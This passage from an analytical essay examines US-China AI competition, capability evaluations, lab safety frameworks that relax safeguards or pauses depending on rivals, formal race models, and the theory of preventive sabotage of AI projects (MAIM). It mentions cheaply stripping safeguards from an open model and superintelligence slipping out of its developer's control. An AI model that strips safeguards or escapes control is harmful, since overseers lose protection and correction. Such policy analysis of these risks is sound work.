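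The timing of the government's action depended more on who had the power to act than on any test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of giving Chinese firms access to Nvidia chips. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted the restrictions for months. Megaspeed had earlier said there was no evidence that it shipped chips to China. Three days after Bessent's complaint, the Commerce Department's export bureau issued the chip rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

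Bessent also said in September that there would be no future if China won the AI race, according to Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc*. A lag estimate can't justify so dark a view of the stakes, and someone who holds that view will want strict controls whether the lag is four months or eight.

The proposed sanctions depend on the claim that Chinese companies built their models by copying others. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that would have the government identify offenders and consider sanctions against them. Officials' claims became firmer over the following months. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee reported that Kratsios had said Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. In August, the Just Security article reported that he "has said" Moonshot distilled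 Fable 5. In November, the chairmen wrote that federal investigations "have found" such copying by major Chinese developers.

Some of that change is legitimate, because three security agencies had published their own accusations in September. But those accusations covered several companies and did not necessarily confirm the July claim about Moonshot. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Chinese companies and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Washington would need evidence about Moonshot in particular before imposing sanctions on it.

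The government also restricted American models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, Straight Arrow News reports. Officials had far better access to those models than to any unreleased Chinese model, so they could at least base the order on a direct test.

### How companies choose Chinese models

Companies seem to give the published evaluations little weight. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. These are sensible criteria, and a firm can measure all of them on its own work. A national lag estimate would add little, because a model that is eight months behind overall can still be good at answering questions about a late booking.

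Security is harder for customers to test, but the large cloud providers mostly leave that testing to them. According to the Just Security article, Microsoft's announcement about R1 is the only time a major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include the open-weight Chinese ones. A small firm may assume that someone has checked a model in a famous company's catalogue when nobody has.

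Anysphere, which had built one of its coding models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The phrase suggests that the company feared a future ban more than a flaw in the model. SpaceX had bought Anysphere in August and develops its own Grok models, so a switch would also suit the new owner. Anysphere's response is not evidence that Kimi K2.5 was unsafe, though the chairmen can count it as a success for their investigation.

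### Safety rules that depend on a rival

Findings about rivals can also change how carefully a developer treats its own models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for each. If another developer produces a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. The reasoning is that a strict filter on one product prevents little harm if everyone can get the same help elsewhere.

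To use the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI does the confirming itself. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. The clause does not require an outside evaluator to agree with its assessment of the rival. The public announcement is therefore the main check, and it works only if outsiders can test the rival's model too.

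GLM-5.3 shows how the conditions might apply. Anyone can download it, so OpenAI could confirm its hacking skills and weak safeguards within days. The House chairmen report that a user can strip out those safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so almost any filter on a closed model would meet the condition of staying more protective. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the judgment about overall risk. Two models can both count as High and still differ greatly in the harm they make possible, and GPT-6 Astra completed a far larger share of Irregular's attack scenarios than GLM-5.3 did. Even allowing for small samples and different scenarios, the public availability of GLM-5.3 is a poor reason to release Astra's full hacking skills.

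A secret rival model would be a harder case because OpenAI could not test it. If an official told OpenAI that a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model at the Critical level, a strict reading of "rigorously confirm" would rule out acting on the report. A company under commercial pressure might read the words less strictly, and no outsider could check the report either.

Anthropic's policy also refers to competitors, but it concerns whether to pause. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Critics can answer that a promise with this condition is weakest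 in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead. Suppose it would pause only if it were at least three months ahead (an invented threshold), and its true lead is six months. By Ihle's estimate, cited earlier, contaminated public tests can make a rival look up to four months closer. Anthropic could then believe it was only two months ahead and not pause. An error in the other direction could make it pause when its policy did not require it to.

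An estimate of Anthropic's lead has to account for American companies as well as Chinese ones. Its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, have closed models, and Anthropic can test only those they have released, so the estimate must include a guess about the models they haven't. Chinese models with downloadable weights are easier to assess than these unreleased models.

### A competitor's report on Z.ai

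Anthropic could benefit in several ways if GLM-5.3 looks dangerous. Its models cost much more than Z.ai's, and a ban on Chinese models would remove a cheap alternative. Sacks has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a "duopoly" that wants to eliminate open-source competition. A dangerous GLM-5.3 would also support Anthropic's long-standing case for tighter export controls. Because Anthropic's policy refers to its lead, a finding that a competitor has nearly matched one of its models could help the company justify not pausing.

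Some of Anthropic's interests weigh against publicizing the result. It had presented Mythos Preview as exceptional and kept it from the public. Reporting that a free model, GLM-5.3, came close only months later is awkward for a company that charges for access to restricted models. The result also gives critics a reason to ask what the restriction achieved. If Anthropic had considered only its commercial interests, it might have stressed the tests on which GLM-5.3 was well behind.

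The better reason to take the finding seriously is that others can easily repeat part of it. Anthropic counted each model's complete attacks on a public benchmark, and anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat that half of the test. Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute all measured substantial skill on the same benchmark, though mostly with a different scoring rule. The figure for Mythos Preview is harder for outsiders to repeat because Anthropic controls access to that model. Independent evidence therefore supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is good at building exploits, but the claim that it is about as good as Mythos Preview still depends largely on Anthropic.

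Anthropic was right to publish. Banks and software companies needed to know that attackers would soon have this skill, and a warning from an interested party is more useful than none. Publication did little to help criminals, since Z.ai was already advertising the model's ability to find flaws. If Anthropic had said nothing, Z.ai would have been left to describe that ability, and it has its own interest in the result. The chairmen could have named Anthropic in their foreword and added the two counts. This would have kept most of the warning's value and let readers judge the company's interest.

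## How a wrong finding can speed a race

A government that believes a rival is catching up may spend more on AI, restrict exports or tell its laboratories to hurry. It may see these steps as defensive, but the rival can't be sure they are and may respond in kind. Political scientists call this problem the *security dilemma*, and it can arise even when nobody wants a conflict. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure.

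One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could threaten German trade and colonies. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany had built its navy against them, but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

Leaders make the dilemma worse when they assume that a rival knows their intentions are peaceful. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that the NATO treaty concerned only armed aggression. He suggested that any country that felt threatened should remember the biblical saying that the guilty "flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet protest was evidence of Soviet aggression, although a frightened government would also have protested.

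A false report can start a build-up. Suppose Washington adds 10 units of AI spending because of one, and each country then answers the other's latest increase with half as much. Together they add 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 units. If they answer with 90% instead of half, the total is 100, and if they match each other fully, it grows without limit. Jervis expects the responses to shrink when defending is cheaper than attacking, because a state can then restore its security by spending less than its rival did. The rival's response also hides the original mistake, because American analysts who look again will find that Chinese spending has grown and may conclude that the report was right.

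American chip controls had a similar effect. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed Beijing to make its own chips a priority (2026). Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of that market before 2023. An American official could now cite the Chinese chip industry as a reason for tighter controls. However, a misreading of American intentions doesn't fully explain Beijing's response, because Washington did want to keep its lead and China had planned since 2014 to become a leading chipmaker.

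How strongly a state reacts also depends on how vulnerable its leaders feel. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the same intelligence report could have reassured one side and terrified the other. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviets moved ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

### A model of a race

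*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

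A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows the capability of every other team as well as its own.

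They state the result for public information without showing the algebra, but it takes only a few steps for two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the laggard has to choose a safety level slightly below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard has no reason to overtake when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

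The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e if its lead, Δ, is smaller than e, and complete safety otherwise, which matches the paper's result. The average gap between two random capabilities is μ/3, so when μ is below e, the average chance of disaster should be 1 − μ/(3e), as Armstrong and colleagues also report.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. In effect, it uses its lead to take precautions, so it takes fewer when its lead is smaller.

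### Adding a mistaken belief

The teams in this model may lack information, but they never have wrong information. The following examples therefore extend the paper.

Keep the enmity at 0.8 and the true lead at 0.4, but suppose a false report convinces the leader that it is only 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The extra risk gains it nothing, because it would have won anyway. Both teams are worse off. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.05, so the laggard would benefit from proving how weak it is. (Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force instead, but he wanted prestige and concessions, which the model leaves out.)

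A leader that overestimates its lead becomes complacent and takes more precautions than its actual lead allows. The result then depends on whether the rival notices.

| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster if the rival sees the leader's choice | Chance of disaster if the rival assumes the leader knows the true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% | 75% |
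| 0.4 (true) | 0.50 | Leader | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | Rival | 65% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | Rival | 40% | 90% |

In the third row, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.35. If it sees the leader's choice, it sets its level just below 0.35, and the chance of disaster is 65%. If it thinks the leader knows the true lead, it expects the leader to choose 0.5 and sets its own level at 0.1, which is just low enough to win if the leader's level is any higher than 0.5. The rival wins, but it could have taken far more precautions and still won, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

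The two errors reduce the leader's expected payoff by very different amounts. The payoff is 0.25 if the leader underestimates its lead, but only 0.07 or 0.02 if it believes the lead is 0.6, because the rival wins. An official who cares mainly about winning therefore has a reason to prefer alarming estimates, much like the analysts in the missile gap who feared defeat more than waste. A country outside the race cares more about the chance of disaster, and neither error is always worse for it.

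The example exaggerates the effect of small errors. Because the higher score always wins, even a tiny overestimate of the lead makes the leader lose. Luck plays a larger part in real research.

### Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

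| Information | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| Private | 63% | 27% |
| Public | 59% | 35% |

Teams are safest when they don't know even their own strength, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. AI developers can test their own models, so this is no longer a realistic option. Whether they should also know each other's strength depends on how much capability matters compared with shortcuts. When capabilities vary widely, it is safer for each team to know only its own, because a team then takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, strong teams take large risks too when they learn that they are closely matched.

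Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If one state's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a difference of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety level again becomes Δ/e.

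In this version, public information leads states that find they are far apart to compete less, but states that find they are close to cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public information is safer unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, it stops being safer when decisiveness (m) reaches 6. But secrecy isn't always much safer in highly decisive races. When the better performer always wins, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49.5% for the same values, whether information is private or public.

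The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. In both, openness can help or harm, and luck makes it more likely to help. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. That would favour sharing information early, but governments can't measure decisiveness directly, so they act on their beliefs about it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration adopted the idea that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could gain lasting dominance. An official who believes this will find a two-month gap much more alarming than one who compares AI to electricity.

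These models assume that "public information" is correct. An official who trusts a wrong report acts as confidently as one who knows the rival's capability, but is mistaken about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model this case, though they cite earlier work in which overestimating a rival increases risk.

Even a correct finding that a rival is far behind may not be reassuring. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states use risky technologies, likewise finds that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, a laggard holds back until it catches up.

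### Evidence from past races and an experiment

The United States started the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got with its own. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but he kept worrying until the first test.

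Fear of Germany explains the start of the Manhattan Project better than the risks taken later. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, but work continued because the project had its own momentum and the war with Japan wasn't over. Correcting a finding may therefore do little to slow a race already under way.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik is a better example of complacency. Before its launch in October 1957, American officials underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed low priority in the American satellite programme. After the launch, he pushed to speed up the delayed Vanguard project. An American satellite test failed that December, and the first American success came in January 1958. Haste may have contributed to the failure, though new rockets often failed anyway.

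Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile gap to show that secrecy can make a race riskier. This case fits their model less well, because the model's danger comes from neglecting safety, whereas the United States mainly built more missiles. The researchers chose their cases as illustrations, and several other explanations fit each one.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that their general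 attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

Looking for other patterns, they found that among players who were level and had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also made more unsafe moves, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the effect of being behind was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that the effect disappeared or even reversed.

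The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them. The players also saw their opponents' real moves, so the results don't show how people respond to a false report. If the stronger pattern holds for companies, a claim that a rival is skipping safety tests could do more harm than a claim that it has a better model. Such a claim would have a direct effect at OpenAI, whose framework lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them.

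A race can also reduce safety without anyone choosing to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers can use today's AI systems to help make the next ones safe. If developers replace each system twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it for this work. More computing power could make up for some of the lost time, but competitors would want it for building better models.

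According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to increase secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy would also leave evaluators with less evidence for their next assessment.

### Other reasons to race, and other goals

All of this assumes that beliefs about a rival drive decisions, but companies also want customers, investors and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete with each other even if no Chinese company built AI models. In the public-information model, the leader considers only the team in second place. If American companies hold the first two places, an error about a Chinese company in third does not affect the leader's decisions unless it makes that company appear to be second. The error matters more to a government that counts all American companies as one team.

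Companies also use the idea of a race to get things they already want. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes companies invoking China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Correcting such a claim may not change the company's plans, but it could stop a government from paying for them.

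Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported think tanks that helped shape American policy on China. Since the article criticizes that policy, the connection is more likely to have softened its argument than inspired it.

A deeper objection is that China may not be pursuing the same goal. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to reach AGI. They stress efficient models, wide adoption and uses such as robots. China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop it. Spending plans also support this objection. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

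If this is right, the race model makes a wrong finding look more dangerous. A leader with no competitor would choose complete safety. In the earlier example, if it wrongly believed a rival was 0.2 behind, it would choose a safety level of 0.25, and the mistake would cause the entire 75% chance of disaster.

But the evidence doesn't rule out competition from China. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI and that China's military wants AI for attack as well as defence, and in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* he himself calls AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". A published plan may also leave out a secret programme, and governments can change their goals. The security dilemma doesn't require both countries to want AGI, because American officials could reasonably fear a China that only wanted better factories and drones.

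President Trump's remarks suggest a different weakness in the model. In a clip that opens Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, he says, "We are leading China by a lot." In the model, a leader who believed this would use the lead to take more care. Yet his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers and achieving "global dominance". Trump may not have meant the boast literally, but a government that sees little danger in AI has no reason to use its lead to improve safety, even if it measures that lead accurately.

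The Action Plan also affected the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line, which describes a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's second-hand account, but American fears could plausibly make Chinese AI less safe in this way.

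## How a wrong finding can lead to sabotage or attack

*Preventive action* means harming a rival now to stop it from gaining an advantage later. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might break into the rival laboratory's computers, cut its power or bomb its data centres. No AI capability evaluation is known to have led to an attack. The concern is based on theories of war and the history of other weapons, including the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons that helped to justify the 2003 invasion.

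### Why bargaining can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments don't instead agree to the outcome they expect from fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 units, the stronger would win a war 80% of the time, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger country expects 80 − 10 = 70 units from a war, and the weaker expects 20 − 10 = 10. Both should therefore prefer any deal that gives the stronger country between 70 and 90 units.

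Such a deal can fail because of *private information*, meaning facts that a government knows about its own strength or determination and its rival doesn't. If the weaker country wrongly thinks the two are evenly matched, it expects 40 units from fighting and will concede at most 60. The stronger country won't accept less than 70, so they can't agree until one of them changes its mind.

The stronger country could try to correct the mistake, but governments often gain from exaggerating their strength, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew much more than the Russians about recent reforms in the Japanese army. If they had announced how good their forces were, the Russians would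 have had no reason to believe them, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to prove it had no secret model would face a similar problem, because a laboratory with such a model would deny it too.

The Russians underestimated their rival. A government that overestimates a rival's present strength should be more willing to make concessions, which makes war less likely in this model. Overestimating how fast the rival is growing is more dangerous.

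Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a rising country and its rival may both want a deal in which the rising country promises not to exploit its strength later, but both know that the promise will be worthless once that country is dominant. The declining country may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon points out that it may have this motive even if it fears only the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not an invasion. For the same reason, a government could dread a rival's lead in AI even if it was sure that the rival would never attack.

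Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Let Δ be the increase in the rising country's chance of winning a war between one round of bargaining and the next, and let d be the share of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. If both governments care enough about the future, the declining country prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

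A declining country has reason to attack when it would gain more by fighting now rather than later than the war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning has to be rising by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose it will actually rise by 15 points, which leaves room for a deal. If a false finding makes the increase look like 35 points, the declining country would conclude that no deal is worth having.

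The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the rival's chance of winning rises by 40 percentage points in four steps of ten, no single step is large enough to make fighting worthwhile. So a report that a laboratory is about to make a sudden leap is more dangerous than a report that it is steadily catching up.

The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In 1914 German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival's growth probably contributes to wars together with other causes. Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims.

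*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It presents the inability to make binding promises as the greater danger. That is plausible if superintelligence would change the balance of power as much and as quickly as the essay predicts, but nobody can yet measure such a change.

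### When an attack seems worth the cost

A government that is considering an attack on an AI project can compare the expected benefit with the cost. The attack seems worthwhile when

p · q · L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive capability, q is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss that the attack would avoid, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose q is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20, in invented units. The government should then attack only if p is above 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.4. If analysts inflate p from 0.3 to 0.5, they reverse the decision. Other errors can have the same effect:

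| What the government believes | p | q | L | C | p · q · L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.30 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 15 | Hold back |
| The rival is closer than it is | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 25 | Attack |
| The attack is more likely to work | 0.30 | 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 21 | Attack |
| Small errors in both | 0.35 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 21 | Attack |
| The loss would be greater | 0.30 | 0.5 | 150 | 20 | 22.5 | Attack |
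| The rival would retaliate less | 0.30 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 15 | Attack |

The error in p could come from counting the same source twice. In the earlier example of a secret Chinese model, this mistake raised the estimate from 30% to 77%. With the gains and losses used here, an official who made this mistake would attack when the evidence didn't justify an attack.

Even a government with perfectly accurate estimates would often attack without any benefit. When p is 0.4, there is a 60% chance that the rival is not about to gain the capability. The attack prevents the loss only 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). In the other 80% of cases, the attacker suffers the consequences of attacking and gains nothing.

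The value of L depends on what people think advanced AI will do to the balance of power, so no evaluation of a model can settle it. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, a 4% chance is enough to justify an attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out the factors that increase or reduce the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. An official who expects AI to matter about as much as the last few generations of software has little reason to attack, however close the rival is.

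The condition treats the country as a single decision-maker, but leaders also have their own interests. Powell shows that a group in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve the group's chances of staying in office.

The condition also leaves out what happens after the attack. An attack on a data centre might delay a project without ending it, as Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor did, so the benefit would be smaller than L. If the rival then hid its work better, the next estimate of p would also be less reliable.

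### Fear of being attacked first

A government that fears a surprise attack may strike first, even if it would prefer peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling (1958)), Thomas Schelling asked whether two such governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling (1980)) begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

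To study this, Schelling gave peace a value of 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack a value of h, and simultaneous attacks a value of 0. The victim of a surprise attack gets −h. Each side also has a chance P of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality, and both sides know this chance. If a country expects its rival to choose peace, its expected payoffs are:

- (1 − P) − Ph if it waits
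- (1 − P)h if it attacks

Waiting is better when P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, for example, both sides choose peace as long as each side's P is below 0.5, no matter how much they think about each other's fears. If either side's P is above 0.5, both attack. Fear does not build up gradually in this model. Fearon cites later work in which Powell also found no such spiral between rational opponents.

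A false finding matters because the model assumes both sides know P. If American officials thought China's P was 0.6 when it was 0.2, they would attack a rival that had chosen to wait. China, unaware of the mistake, would have no reason to expect the attack.

Schelling found a spiral when he added imperfect warning systems to his model. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but gives more false alarms, and a false alarm can lead a country to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. If one country becomes more afraid and makes its system more sensitive, the other faces a greater risk of a mistaken attack and so has a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

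Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country's chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis is 1% plus two-thirds of the other's chance. Both chances are then 3%. If a false finding frightens one country enough to raise its starting 1% to 2%, its total chance rises to 4.8%. The other country's chance rises to 4.2%, even though it never believed the finding.

Both countries would be safer if they agreed to use less sensitive warning systems, but each would find it hard to check the other's orders for responding to a warning. Schelling suggests that the richer country might pay to improve the other's warning system. Human judgment can also interrupt escalation, as it did during Able Archer in 1983, when an American general chose not to answer a Soviet alert with one of his own.

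Fear of a first strike probably does more to worsen a crisis than to start one. According to Fearon, European leaders in 1914 strongly believed that attacking first was an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years and only began to worry about it late in the crisis. A finding about AI would therefore be most dangerous if it arrived during a dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

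### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could discourage a reckless race. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacks can expect devastating retaliation.

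The best case for MAIM starts with a country whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The country has a strong reason to stop the project, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and the system may endanger everyone if the rival loses control. The country may also have the means, because a large AI project depends on data centres and power supplies that hackers or missiles can reach. If every major power understands this, none of them gains much by racing for dominance, since the others would sabotage the attempt. The threat of sabotage could then keep the peace without anyone carrying it out, even between governments that don't trust each other enough to sign a treaty.

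*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists steps states could take against rivals, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. It says this situation could arise by default, since states could sabotage their rivals without first agreeing on any doctrine. It also acknowledges that the threat alone could persuade states to avoid provocative projects.

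#### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM works only if governments can observe their rivals' projects. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, identifies a key assumption behind stopping AI projects by force, which is that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect early enough to prevent superintelligence. MIRI doesn't object to force in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries in an agreement to stop advanced AI development should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

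Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal relies heavily on espionage to observe rivals, and calls for more transparency and inspections to reduce the risk of misreading them. Inspections would help, but the rival would have to let inspectors in, and a government that fears sabotage may not want to show foreigners where its most important computers are. Without inspections, intelligence agencies would have to judge secret models from chips, buildings and informants. The dispute over DeepSeek's chips, in which Wang himself took part, shows how uncertain this evidence can be.

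A government that observes its rivals poorly can miss a secret project, which it then can't deter. It can also mistake ordinary research for a secret project and may sabotage that research.

The task may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that MAIM will be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving. If developers need much less computing power to build a dangerous system, they could use smaller sites that are harder to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that countries could reduce their AI capabilities and infrastructure to lengthen *breakout time*, the time a project would need to reach a dangerous level. That would give outsiders more time to check a worrying report before acting on it.

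#### Deciding what justifies sabotage

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone recognises a nuclear attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no such line. AI progress consists of many training runs, new tools and small improvements, and two governments could easily disagree about which of these steps had crossed a line. A Chinese laboratory might think it was only catching up with a released American model, while American officials thought it was seeking dominance.

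Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. MAIM would be hardest to use in that period, since governments would have to act before they knew how close a rival was to AGI.

Defenders of MAIM can answer that a government has options between doing nothing and bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that lets states begin with limited measures. Limited measures make a single mistake less damaging, but probably make mistakes more common. Suppose a quiet cyberattack has only a 20% chance of stopping a project worth 100 units to prevent, but has a downside of just 5 units. By the condition above, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.25, compared with 0.4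 for the larger attack. A government would therefore act on weaker evidence, and its rival might respond with something more serious.

#### Retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it threatens to attack a country that has only built something. The victim may not accept that it provoked the attack and may feel entitled to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this could lead to nuclear escalation. It also argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a chance that someone has not heard of it. A president unaware of MAIM, for example, could treat a cyberattack on an American laboratory as the start of a war.

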